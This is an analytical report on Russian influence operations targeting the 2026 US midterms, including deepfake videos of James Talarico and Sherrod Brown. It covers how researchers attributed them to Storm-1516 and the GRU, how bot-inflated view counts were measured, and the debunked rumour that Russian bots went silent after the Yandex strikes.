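Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about who is behind an operation. Calling the Talarico videos Russian means claiming that they are fake, that Storm-1516 made them, and that the Russian state directs Storm-1516. A phone call to the man supposedly shown in a video can settle whether it is fake. Analysts have to compare the video with Storm-1516's earlier work to link it to the operation. They need evidence about people, money and orders to show that the state directs the operation, and social media posts rarely contain such evidence.

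Doubts about each step of an attribution compound. For example, an analyst might be 90% sure that Storm-1516 made a video and 80% sure that Russian military intelligence directs Storm-1516. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Readers who see only "Russia" in a headline can't tell how sure the researchers were of either judgement.

### Matching a fake with earlier ones

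VIGINUM, the French service that counted 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025, explained its evidence in unusual detail in a report that its parent body, SGDSN, published in May 2025.

Some clues are in the videos. VIGINUM estimated that the operators had recruited people to act or narrate in more than half of the operations. The same French-speaking man appeared in three of them, twice in Paris and once in the ski resort of Courchevel. Most of the performers in the French and English videos had strong Eastern European accents. The operators also made careless mistakes, such as dating a fake *Independent* article later than the day they first posted it.

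The same man appearing in several posts is strong evidence that they share a source, because few other forgers would hire him. A shared theme is much weaker evidence, because anyone who saw the press coverage of the false accusation against Tim Walz in 2024 could have copied the idea of a former pupil accusing a politician who used to teach.

Researchers can also link one fake to another through the accounts that first post them. VIGINUM found throwaway accounts, opened for a single operation, in 45 of the 77 cases. Three YouTube accounts that carried unrelated stories in September 2023 were all opened on September 30, 2022, which suggests the operators bought them from one supplier. The operators sometimes delete these accounts or make them private soon after posting, so researchers have to save copies quickly.

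Accounts that spread the fakes tend to last longer. VIGINUM found that a fairly stable group of pro-Russian influencers shared almost every story, some within hours of its first appearance. It judged that someone had probably asked them to, but also listed many accounts, websites and politicians that had probably picked up the stories for their own reasons.

These groups are often hard to tell apart. An account that reposts every rumour damaging to Democrats will eventually share several of Storm-1516's. A history of sharing its stories is therefore stronger evidence if the account posts an obscure one early and ignores similar rumours from elsewhere. The reasoning can also become circular. If analysts attribute a new fake because of who shared it, and then add everyone else who shared it to their list of suspects, one mistake can lead to others.

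Timing can reveal coordination that isn't visible in the posts alone. On October 20, 2023, someone registered the website azov-france.fr, which VIGINUM links with high confidence to the Internet Research Agency, the old troll factory. Ten days later, Storm-1516 released a video that gave the site publicity, in which an Algerian man claimed to have joined Ukraine's Azov battalion. Accounts tied to the troll factory then spread the video. VIGINUM concluded that the people behind the site and the video must have worked together.

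Websites also leave technical records, including a registration date and an IP address, the number that identifies a server. One fake French news site shared an IP address with at least 11 other sites linked to John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy. By comparing these kinds of records, VIGINUM connected 293 sites to Dougan's network. Researchers used similar technical evidence to help examine 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026).

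Hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one server, so a shared address proves little unless other details match too. According to VIGINUM, since January 2024 the operators have increasingly used Cloudflare, a service that conceals a site's real address, and have given nearly every site a different design. They have also stopped making mistakes that researchers had described in public. Publishing evidence lets others check it, but it also shows the operators what to change.

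Some clues are deliberately false. At least twice, the operators doctored material so that a Ukrainian Telegram channel seemed to have published it first. In March 2024 they spread a claim that the US State Department was running Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation.

### How sure researchers were about the Talarico and Brown videos

The Talarico videos and the Brown newscast are almost certainly fake. People whose identities the makers used have denied the claims, and Lead Stories found the broadcast used to make the fake newscast. This evidence does not depend on AI detectors or on who made the videos.

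The link to Storm-1516 is not certain. In the AP story carried by MPR News, Darren Linvill judged both videos "likely" to come from the network because they resembled its earlier work and accounts that shared them had shared its fakes before. NPR reported that Linvill and several research groups attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516, without saying how confident they were. Meduza, citing NBC News, named Graphika and Alethea as two of those groups.

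Agreement between three teams reduces the risk that one of them made a mistake. But the teams looked at largely the same posts on X, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three findings based on separate material would be. Hany Farid, the deepfake specialist, said only that the Talarico video was "consistent with" earlier campaigns, without saying who made it.

The 15 bots make it less likely that an American who wanted to hurt Talarico copied Storm-1516's style and that the usual accounts then shared the result because they liked it. The bots reposted the original immediately, even though it came from an almost unknown account, and a lone imitator would have needed to own or rent them. The case against an imitator would be even stronger if the same bots had promoted earlier Storm-1516 stories, but NPR reported such a history only for the three large accounts.

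Neither video was reported to have spread through a fake news site, so researchers had no server or registration record to examine. X's records may contain more, such as the addresses from which the account owners logged in. X suspended the accounts that first posted the videos for breaking its rules, but the suspensions did not establish a link to Russia.

| Claim | Talarico videos | Brown newscast |
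|---|---|---|
| The video is fake | Almost certain: the former pupil denied appearing in it | Almost certain: Lead Stories found the original broadcast, and a former intern denied the claims |
| Storm-1516 made it | "Likely", according to Linvill; Graphika and Alethea also attribute it to the operation | "Likely", according to Linvill; the Gnida Project also attributes it to the operation |
| The Russian state directed it | Inferred from the operation's links to military intelligence | Inferred in the same way |

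### The evidence for Russian military intelligence

The public case against the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, begins with Dougan's websites. In October 2024, *The Washington Post* reported, based on documents from a European intelligence service, that the GRU had helped Dougan obtain a server for producing AI text and deepfakes. According to VIGINUM's summary of the documents, Western hosting companies had blocked several of his sites around the time he may have asked for this help.

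On December 31, 2024, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and its director, Valery Korovin. The Treasury said the GRU had paid the center to run a server and fake news sites. Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian ultranationalist philosopher, founded the center in the early 2000s.

VIGINUM checked these accusations against its own findings. It confirmed that Storm-1516 used Dougan's sites almost every time. It could not confirm that the think tank took a direct part in the operation, but it found close ties between Dougan, Korovin, the centre and a man named Yury Khoroshenky. Others have publicly accused Khoroshenky of financing and coordinating Storm-1516. VIGINUM describes him in its summary as a "potential" officer of Unit 29155, a section of the GRU, and in its report treats coordination by Russian intelligence as a possibility.

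The French government was less consistent. Its Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued the day VIGINUM published, describes Storm-1516 as "created by Russia as part of its information war," but also says only that the operation is "reportedly linked" to people and organisations in Russia, some of them close to the government.

Western and Ukrainian intelligence officials later tied Storm-1516 to Unit 29155, according to the summary of Bloomberg's Big Take episode. The unit is also linked to the attempt to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. The officials say Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official, oversees the operation. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making these accusations, but they may still be true.

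Microsoft describes Storm-1516 differently, as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, a privately owned troll factory. The descriptions are compatible, since former troll factory staff could be making the fakes while the GRU pays for servers. VIGINUM found that at least 17 of the foreign news outlets through which Storm-1516 laundered its stories had already served the troll factory, and thought former employees might have passed on their methods.

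The number of independent sources for the GRU's role is unclear, because most of the public statements rest on intelligence that governments have not released, and several governments may be relying on the same documents. DFRLab's *Social Media* listing for September 17, 2026, accurately describes the operation as "publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence".

The evidence that the GRU supported the operation's websites is fairly strong, because the US Treasury reached much the same conclusion as the newspaper. There is weaker evidence that GRU officers choose the stories, since a funder can set broad aims and let contractors choose the victims. The accounts of the Talarico and Brown videos mention no order, payment or message from a Russian official.

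### The classified report

American intelligence agencies can use intercepted messages and informants as well as public posts, so they may know who gave the orders. On October 21, two weeks before the vote, Jim Himes and Mark Warner told reporters what they could about the agencies' latest assessment. According to Reuters, they had asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for the briefing.

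They said Russia was trying to damage Democrats and voters' confidence in the election, much as it had in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Meduza, citing an interview the two gave to Politico, added that according to the report Moscow was using AI tools to do so. Himes said the assessment also covered influence efforts by China, Iran and North Korea.

Neither lawmaker gave details of the Russian material, because the report is classified. Matishak noted that both hedged about how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been. Warner mentioned Talarico and Jon Ossoff as targets of fake AI advertisements, but cited news reports as the source. The remarks therefore do not show that the intelligence agencies had independently traced the Talarico videos to Russia.

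Himes and Warner are both Democrats, so reports of a Russian campaign against their party are politically useful to them. But they also passed on the report's finding that Russia opposes Ukraine's supporters in either party, which they would have had a reason to leave out if they wanted only to present Democrats as Russia's victims.

Republicans on the two committees could also object if Himes and Warner had misdescribed the assessment. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, had arranged another election security briefing for the following week, which shows interest in the subject but not agreement with Himes. The White House and Clayton's office did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment.

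The public may eventually be able to check the attribution. The intelligence agencies released a declassified version of their assessment of the 2022 midterms in December 2023, more than a year after that vote.

The Russian Embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters or the AP either. Russia's earlier denials of meddling are general and do not address the accounts, servers or payments that researchers have described. A bare denial is little help in judging whether the accusation is true, because a government would deny a covert operation whether or not it was running one.

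### Who warned voters in 2024 and in 2026

In 2024 much of the warning came from the federal government. *Foreign election meddling extends to Congressional races* (Klepper, 2024) reported that on October 7 intelligence officials publicly said Russia, China and Cuba were running influence operations aimed at House and Senate races. Later that month the FBI, the intelligence director's office and the cybersecurity agency CISA took a day to dispute the fake video of torn ballots in Bucks County.

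In 2026 the AP asked CISA about the Talarico and Brown videos and got no response. Voters heard about the fakes mainly from researchers, fact-checkers, journalists and the two Democratic lawmakers. In September, officials had also told *The New York Times* about the Russian campaign, but anonymously.

The fact-checker Lead Stories published on the Talarico videos within a day, about as fast as the agencies had responded in Bucks County. But fact-checkers had neither the standing of a government nor access to secret intelligence about who was responsible. A warning from the Trump administration might also have persuaded some Republicans who would dismiss one from Himes or Warner, because the administration would have been defending a candidate of the opposing party.

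#### The federal cuts

By then the administration had closed or cut several of the offices that had done this work:

- **The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.** Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025. Bondi's memo gave two reasons, freeing resources for more pressing priorities and ending the risk of further "weaponization" of law enforcement.
- **The State Department's office against foreign information manipulation.** Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 and accused it of having spent millions of dollars to censor Americans.
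- **The Foreign Malign Influence Center.** Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that the centre's work was redundant and that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.
- **CISA's work on false election claims.** The agency put staff who had done this work on leave in early 2025. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had argued that CISA had strayed far from its mission.

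The censorship complaint was mostly about officials who contacted social media companies over Americans' posts. It applies less well to a public statement that a video is Russian, which leaves the video online and lets people judge for themselves. The redundancy argument would be stronger if other offices had taken over the public warnings. The agencies still collected intelligence on Russia in 2026, since they produced the assessment that Himes and Warner read, but much less of it reached voters through official statements.

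Democrats had been complaining about this for more than a year. In September 2025, Warner and Senator Alex Padilla said they were concerned that Gabbard might have told the agencies to stop disclosing foreign interference attempts (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2025). In a letter the following January, Warner and Himes accused Gabbard of dismantling the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which they called the product of bipartisan legislation (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026).

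Gabbard told a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, that the agencies had identified no foreign threat to the midterms. *Top US spy says no foreign threats to November elections* (Zengerle, Chiacu and Landay, 2026) also reports that Warner said the annual threat assessment had left out foreign election interference for the first time since 2017. Gabbard's statement may have been narrowly accurate, because the known fakes about the midterms came months later. But Storm-1516 had been attacking Magyar in Hungary that winter and had targeted the previous American election.

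In a letter of July 2, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that the intelligence director's office had given their committee only one briefing on threats to the 2026 elections, and only at staff level. They asked for monthly briefings. After the Armenian election, members of both parties asked the administration to study what Russia's methods there might mean for the midterms, according to *Ross leads lawmakers in calling for federal review of Russian election interference*, from Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office. By October, Himes and Warner were reporting better access under Clayton, as DiMolfetta wrote, but they still could not tell voters most of what they learned.

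### How often Community Notes flagged the fakes

On X, volunteers can also add warnings, called Community Notes, directly under a post. Other contributors rate each note, and it becomes visible only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control which notes appear, but it also delays them, especially when a fake is about a candidate whom half the raters dislike.

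Bloomberg's reporters checked nearly 200 Storm-1516 posts and found correction notes on fewer than 20% of them, according to the Big Take summary from May 2026. That is a share of posts rather than views, and the most popular fakes may have been more likely to get a note. The figure also predates the midterm fakes and doesn't show how long the notes took to appear. A note added after two days does little against a fake like the Talarico video, which drew most of its known views within the first day.

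AI may speed up the writing of notes. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter, reported in May that AI was now writing more than half of them. But disagreement among human raters still delays a note, even if AI drafted it in seconds.

While Bloomberg was investigating, X removed only about 20 of the accounts that frequently spread Storm-1516's stories, and it declined to comment. One of the removed accounts, Johnny Midnight, had more than 630,000 followers and had published almost 60 of the operation's fakes, more than any other account. X banned it after Bloomberg got in touch but reinstated it a week later without explanation, according to Meduza. Since February 2024 the account has carried a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy and which makes posts more visible. The European Union fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because such checkmarks can mislead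 people about who is behind an account.

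## How researchers measured the campaign's reach

News stories about a fake usually give its view count, the platform's count of how often it displayed the post. X shows this number under each post, so anyone can quote it within minutes. Readers mostly want to know the fake's reach, meaning how many real people saw it, but outsiders cannot look that up.

View counts differ from the number of people reached even when nobody inflates them. Someone who scrolls past a post twice produces two views, and a display can count even if the person never plays the video. Views also come from all over the world, while only Texans could vote in James Talarico's Senate race. The posts on X about Moldova's 2025 election had many times more views than the country has people.

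A post with 10,000 genuine views cannot have reached many more than 10,000 people on X. That limit applies only to the one post, because every copy has its own count and a screenshot in a private message has none. If software has added views, the real audience may be far smaller than the count.

### Better signals than the total

Researchers can learn more from how a view count grows than from its total. When people spread a post, each new sharer shows it to a different set of followers, so views build up over hours or days, jump when a large account joins in, and tail off gradually. Views from bots stop once the bots have delivered their quota. Researchers have to record the count repeatedly from the start to see this difference, because by the next morning a post spread by people and one boosted by bots can both show 200,000 views.

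Engagement per view is easier to check afterwards. Engagement includes likes, reposts and replies. A post with 200,000 views and 1,000 likes has one like for every 200 views, but with only 10 likes it would have one for every 20,000. Normal rates vary because people respond differently to a joke and to grim news, so a fair comparison needs similar posts from similar accounts. Still, if 200,000 people had really seen a famous actor call Democrats criminals, more than a handful would have reacted.

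According to Odessa Journal, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Matryoshka videos on TikTok with ten times more likes than views, which suggests that someone bought likes but not views. On Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, the network's posts averaged fewer than one like each.

Likes can be bought, so a healthy ratio doesn't prove that an audience is real. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre linked to the alliance, buys fake engagement to test how well platforms stop it. In one round of tests across seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes and other interactions. Platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts the team identified, their best result so far in the series, but the engagement was still cheap and easy to buy.

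It matters who reposts, because fifteen bots and fifteen Texans with ordinary accounts produce the same number of reposts, but only the Texans are likely to have friends who vote in Texas. Even reposts from outside an operation can mislead. In 2024, DFRLab caught Chinese bots amplifying Matryoshka-style videos, and those bots had no connection to American voters.

Researchers also check whether a claim has appeared on other platforms, in podcasts or in newspapers. This is a sign of success only if someone outside the operation chose to repeat it. According to The Insider, Matryoshka's operators generally publish the same material on several platforms themselves, so a claim can appear on all of them without having an audience.

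### The celebrity clips and the Talarico video

Several of the best-known figures for the midterm fakes come from Bloomberg and NBC News, whose findings Meduza summarised. *Mother Jones* estimated the real audience for one Matryoshka post. That estimate deserves more caution than the others because it appears in The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage.

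Two more figures come from partisan writers. In the conservative column *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, Greenfield (2026) quoted the broadcaster MS NOW on how few people had responded to the celebrity clips. In *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, Shalev (2026) gave an early count for the Texas video.

| Date | Material | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 12 | Matryoshka's most popular celebrity posts | Dozens of interactions | MS NOW, quoted by Greenfield |
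| October 16 | Matryoshka's posts on X | Up to 200,000 views in the first hour, then no more; almost no likes or reposts | Bloomberg, via Meduza |
| By October 16 | One Matryoshka post with an inflated count | Probably a few thousand real X users | *Mother Jones*, via The Stochastic Parrot |
| October 21 | Talarico video | More than 500,000 views | Shalev |
| October 20–21 | One of the two Talarico videos | Roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours | Alethea, via NPR |
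| By October 23 | One post accusing Talarico | More than 1.3 million views | NBC News, via Meduza |
| October 27 | Copies of the fakes about Talarico and Sherrod Brown | Hundreds of shares for some | AP, via MPR News |

A post that gains 200,000 views in an hour gains about 55 a second. A celebrity's account might do that, but Matryoshka's accounts had hardly any followers. The sudden stop in views is even harder to explain if the viewers were real people, because some of them would have found the post later. Bots are by far the best explanation, and Political Wire quoted Bloomberg as describing "an army of bots" that the operators used to inflate the counts.

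If "a few thousand" means 3,000, a post with 200,000 views had only about one real viewer for every 67 views. Scores of such clips could together have reached well over a hundred thousand people if each had drawn different viewers, but much of the audience probably overlapped.

It is unclear why the operators inflate views and mostly neglect likes. A high view count makes a post look popular to anyone who sees it, and may be meant to get X to recommend it. The operators may also want impressive figures to show whoever pays them.

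The Talarico count grew more believably. The three large accounts joined in only after about 12 hours, so most of the 857,000 views probably came in the second half of the day, at roughly 70,000 an hour. That is slower than Matryoshka's best hour, and it followed the arrival of accounts that had an audience, including one with 185,000 followers, according to Shalev.

These figures make it likely that many real people saw the video. They do not show how many people did, or how many of those viewers lived in Texas, watched to the end or believed the accusation. Someone could also have bought some of the views. The simplest check for this is to compare likes and reposts with views, but neither NPR nor Meduza gave the number of likes and reposts.

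The totals of 500,000, 857,000 and 1.3 million views may not measure the same thing, so they don't necessarily show one video's steady rise. Alethea counted views of a video, possibly across several posts, while NBC News counted views of a single post. By late on October 21, the original post and those of the three large accounts were gone. The post that passed 1.3 million views either did so before it disappeared or belonged to another account and stayed up. If it stayed up, the removals did less to contain the story than they seemed to.

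The copies that the AP found on October 27 are some evidence of wider reach, because some had far more shares than Matryoshka's most popular posts in September had total interactions. Bots may account for part of that too, but when an accusation keeps appearing in new posts after the main accounts have dropped it, people are probably choosing to share it.

### Nimmo's Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, a British investigator of influence operations, proposed another way to compare them in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. His scale has six categories, based on how far the material has travelled from the community where the operators planted it rather than on view counts.

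| Category | What has happened | Matryoshka's midterm clips | Storm-1516's Talarico videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | Best fit | Went further |
| Two | It spreads to several communities on one platform, or stays in one community on several platforms | Fits only if the operators posted the clips beyond X | Best fit |
| Three | It spreads to several communities on several platforms | No evidence | Possible, because copies remained online |
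| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Only reports that the clips were fake | Only reports that the videos were fake |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | No known case | No known case |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | No known case | No known case |

Matryoshka's September clips belong in Category One because the posts The Insider described were all on X and almost nobody outside the network shared them. The operators could reach Category Two by posting the same clips on other platforms, without winning over anyone new. This is a weakness of the scale, because a rating can reflect the operator's own effort as well as the audience's interest.

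The Talarico videos met the harder test for Category Two, because accounts with their own audiences shared them. The AP did not say where it found the surviving copies. If some were on Facebook or TikTok and ordinary users had shared them there, the videos would belong in Category Three.

Several national news organisations covered both sets of fakes, but this coverage does not put them in Category Four because the journalists reported that the material was false. If such coverage counted, every operation that a newspaper exposed would rank as a success, and researchers could no longer use the scale to distinguish exposed operations from successful ones.

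A ranking applies only to one story at one time, because a story that hardly anyone has noticed can move up several categories in an afternoon if someone influential shares it. NBC News found in 2024 that some of Storm-1516's earlier videos had reached members of Congress, and those that members repeated would rank in Category Five. Matryoshka may also have reached Category Five once, if JD Vance took the claim about Ukrainian interference in Hungary's election from the network and not from Viktor Orbán's government.

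The scale also ignores audience size at each stage. A video that a million people watch on X stays in Category Two, while a claim in one small newspaper could count as Category Four. The scale is therefore most useful alongside the other signals.

### The week Russian bots supposedly went silent

In mid-October, researchers got an unplanned test of their methods from a rumour about Russian accounts. Between October 7 and 11, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine. Within a day of the third strike, people on X were claiming that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Germany's AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK, and among critics of Anthony Fauci, the former American health official.

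Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, published on October 13, examined six of the most widely shared posts, which had a combined 6.3 million views. DiResta (2026) writes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also promoted the theory.

The evidence most people cited for a Russian bot farm collapse was a chart from Cloudflare Radar, a public dashboard of internet traffic. It showed that on October 11, automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. The chart was genuine, but it counted a different kind of bot. Most of Yandex's automated traffic comes from its web crawler, which visits pages and indexes them for the search engine, and the crawler stopped when the data centres failed. *Yandex bot traffic drop isn’t a Russian bot farm collapse* (Radauskas, 2026) explained this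 on October 12, while the rumour was still spreading.

As people shared the chart, their claims strayed further from its data. One version, with 674,000 views, put Reform UK's logo beside the chart and said the party's traffic had collapsed, though the chart contains no data on the party. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a different chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%, and said this would be telling if confirmed. The next day the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity. Graphika found that Zdechovský's chart named no platform or source.

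By Nimmo's criteria, the rumour about Russian bots spread further than the Talarico videos. A mainstream newspaper and a head of state repeated it, and many of the people who shared it worry about disinformation.

#### Graphika's check

Graphika already kept maps of online political communities, so it could count posts from the accounts in them. It compared Sunday, October 11, with the Sunday before because how much people post varies by day of the week.

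| AfD-related communities | October 4 | October 11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4% |
| Accounts that posted | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1.4% |
| Posts per account | 40.5 | 39.5 | −2.6% |

Over the previous 11 weeks, the number of Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38%, so a 4% dip was ordinary. A 56% drop from October 4 would have left about 18,500 posts. Graphika also found that none of the communities in the rumour had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces, where an outage at a Russian company would have the most effect.

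This is strong evidence against a collapse, but some covert accounts may still have gone quiet. Graphika counted everyone in the community, and most of them may be ordinary AfD supporters. The bot network that first shared the Talarico videos had 15 accounts, and a covert group of that size could vanish from a community of about a thousand without visibly changing the totals. The number of active accounts did fall by 15 between the two Sundays, but changes that small happen every week, and there is no reason to think those accounts were bots.

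A count of posts would also miss bots that don't post. The software that adds views to Matryoshka's clips may not post at all, so nobody could tell from the AfD figures whether it was running. To detect a change in covert activity, researchers need a list of accounts they have already linked to Russia.

LetsData, a Ukrainian company that monitors disinformation, had such a list. Its co-founder, Ksenia Iliuk, said the Russia-linked networks it tracks had kept their usual weekly rhythm after the strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Disinformation monitor LetsData*). Her account is closer to what people wanted to know, but it depends on LetsData having identified the accounts correctly and doesn't cover networks the company hasn't found.

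There was also little reason to expect a collapse. The technology researcher Lukasz Olejnik pointed out that troll farms post through proxies, hijacked devices and Western cloud services, so they do not need Yandex's computers. Hired influencers do not need them either. Olejnik (2026) called the rumour dangerous because people were hearing before an election that the threat had gone. Nine days after the last strike, 15 bots reposted the Talarico videos as soon as they appeared.

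The strikes may still have caused Russian operators some trouble. In an analysis for CeMAS, *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, Holnburger (2026) agreed that the viral charts were misleading but thought the attack could have consequences.

### What outsiders can no longer measure

America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a web page that tracked the rumour, rated its credibility "low" and listed the evidence that would raise the rating. The editors would have changed it to "mixed" if independent data had shown a drop in posting, and to "credible" if researchers had tied a drop to the strikes. A "confirmed" rating required the platforms themselves to link named operations to Yandex.

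Only platforms can provide that last kind of proof, because they hold records that outsiders never see. Researchers work from public posts, which have become harder to collect. X ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and the following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to follow popular posts on Facebook and Instagram. The European Union's 2025 fine on X was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

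*Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* (Heer, 2026) quotes DiResta, who has studied online manipulation for years and argues that investigators have become less able to test claims about it. Platforms have restricted their data, and "disinformation" has become a politically contentious word. DiResta thinks this is one reason the Yandex rumour was so hard to check. Much of the supposed confirmation came from people who felt that social media had become more pleasant, and few of them had measured anything.

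Heer, by contrast, argues that people who blame foreign propaganda for hostility online may overlook the platforms that reward that hostility and the neighbours who take part in it. Without better data on how much of it comes from abroad, people can believe whichever explanation they prefer.

The same shortage limits what outsiders can learn about the Talarico video. X probably has records of how many separate accounts saw it, roughly where their owners were, and how long they watched. Its staff could use those records to estimate how many Texans the video reached, after subtracting the accounts they believed to be bots. Outsiders had only the public view count and whatever they saved before the posts disappeared.

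Several of the teams that can still collect posts on a large scale are companies, such as Alethea and LetsData, that sell their monitoring to clients. Their counts may be accurate, but few people have the data to repeat them. Graphika partly avoided this problem in the Yandex case by also checking figures from Reddit that anyone could look up.

### Whether exposure enlarges the audience

Journalists who expose a fake may give it more viewers than its makers could. Greenfield complained in September that hardly anyone had seen the celebrity clips before MS NOW reported on them, and that dozens of interactions were not going to swing an election.

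Greenfield has a point about the numbers. If a Matryoshka post reaches a few thousand people, almost any national news story about it will reach more. Matryoshka's operators also invite coverage by sending their fakes to newsrooms. Recorded Future (2024) found that they added QR codes to the fakes, supposedly so that people could verify the material.

However, the extra audience mostly learns that the video is fake and part of a Russian operation, which is different from taking it for a CNN report. Some readers will remember the accusation and forget that it was false, but none of the published figures measure how many.

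Matryoshka's view counts suggest, though only as indirect evidence, that news coverage did not send many readers to the original posts. Such traffic would have made the counts rise again, but Bloomberg found that they did not move at all after the first hour. The Insider's decision to withhold its links may have helped.

Editors faced a different choice with the Talarico video because it already had hundreds of thousands of views by the end of October 21. The case for reporting on an individual fake generally gets stronger as the fake moves up Nimmo's scale. For a clip still in Category One, describing the network and its methods usually makes more sense than debunking each accusation.

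Reporters can also limit how much of a fake they repeat. NPR called the accusation baseless in the written version of Bond's story, without describing it or naming the candidate. The AP named Talarico and Brown but left out what the videos accused them of. It described a former pupil speaking to the camera, so a voter who had seen the Talarico video could recognise it, while other readers learned only that such a fake existed.

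## Election day and the evidence on effects

Researchers told NPR in October to expect more fakes around November 3, particularly about voting and ballot processing. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 or Matryoshka released any that spread widely. False stories about ballots circulated, but the best-documented ones arose from equipment failures or came from a Facebook page with no known link to Russia.

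### The last days before the vote

The false newscast about Troy Jackson, the Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, was one of the last fakes before the vote to be publicly tied to Storm-1516. It claimed that Jackson had threatened to cut staff in half with an axe, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises fact-checks by Lead Stories. Jackson has worked as a logger, and the makers apparently started from his biography, as they had with James Talarico's teaching job. YAC News adds that they dubbed a synthetic voice over a genuine local broadcast, the same method used for the Sherrod Brown clip. These similarities somewhat strengthen the link to Storm-1516.

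Lead Stories also looked into a claim that dozens of election workers had said two former Pennsylvania officials, Tom Wolf and Kathy Boockvar, ordered them to destroy ballots cast for Trump. The story began on a Facebook page categorized as "comedian", but people copied it to other platforms without that label. Its resemblance to Storm-1516's 2024 video of torn ballots is not enough to connect it to Russia, and the label doesn't rule out a connection, since anyone can call a page comedy.

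Another fake was a post in which Trump supposedly declared victory in the midterms and called ballot counting a waste of time. Lead Stories did not find it on Trump's Truth Social account or in an archive of his posts.

### November 3

Misinformation about voting irregularities appeared online early on election day, according to PBS News' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026), an Associated Press story. There were no verified cases of wrongdoing in the hours before polls closed. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* that equipment problems in New York and Florida had prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote.

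Another AP story, KSL's *Election Day unfolds with relatively few problems including weather, machine issues*, describes problems in two counties. In Westchester County, outside New York City, scanners rejected paper ballots because of a program update made after the equipment's initial testing. Voters could still cast ballots, which went into emergency bags to be counted later. In Broward County, Florida, a new safety feature malfunctioned and delayed voting for 20 minutes, and some people left without voting.

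Problems like these give propagandists real events to misrepresent. A propagandist can add a misleading caption to a photograph of uncounted ballots going into a bag, and a check that would expose a staged video won't discredit the photograph, because the bag and the ballots are real. Americans were making misleading claims of this kind without foreign help, so a Russian operation had less reason to stage its own scene.

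Threats also disrupted voting in Ohio. Just before 10:30 a.m., officials told voters to leave Beverley Elementary School in Toledo because of a bomb threat, according to KOA's *Bomb Threats Reported At Elementary School Polling Stations In Ohio* (2026). Minutes later, a second threat emptied another school, and several more in the area received threats. Election staff brought in extra machines so people could vote outdoors, and police cleared the first school shortly after noon.

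It is unclear who made the threats. Some of the 2024 bomb threats came from Russian email domains, but that is a weak reason to blame Russia again, because Americans send threats too. On the same day, PBS News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026) reported charges against an Oklahoma City man whom federal authorities accused of sending white powder and warnings about treason to public officials before both the 2024 and 2026 elections.

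Election Day went well overall. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reported that "nothing extraordinary happened on Election Day." David Becker, who runs the Center for Election Innovation and Research, told the AP it was "remarkable" to have so few issues and suggested that heavy early voting had helped.

Several groups were watching for fakes, including Lead Stories, the AP and five other newsrooms, which had agreed to track midterm misinformation together. But *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had described weakening cooperation between federal agencies and their state and industry partners. When officials share less, they are likely to notice and announce fewer fakes. Official silence in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of Russian restraint than it would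 have been in 2024.

A full official account may take years. Matishak (2026), in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, described a classified assessment of the 2024 vote that US spy agencies completed in 2025. The public learned of its findings from anonymous sources in September 2026, 22 months after the election. With the same delay, the findings of a 2026 assessment would become public in September 2028, near the end of the next presidential campaign. The agencies found that Russia's influence efforts in 2024 were the most significant of any country's. Their finding that nobody successfully interfered is not a measure of how many voters those efforts swayed.

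### Talarico's victory

Talarico won the Texas Senate race. He is the first Democrat the state has elected to the Senate since 1988, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026). No Democrat had won any statewide race there since 1994 (Elliott, 2026, *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race, AP Calls*).

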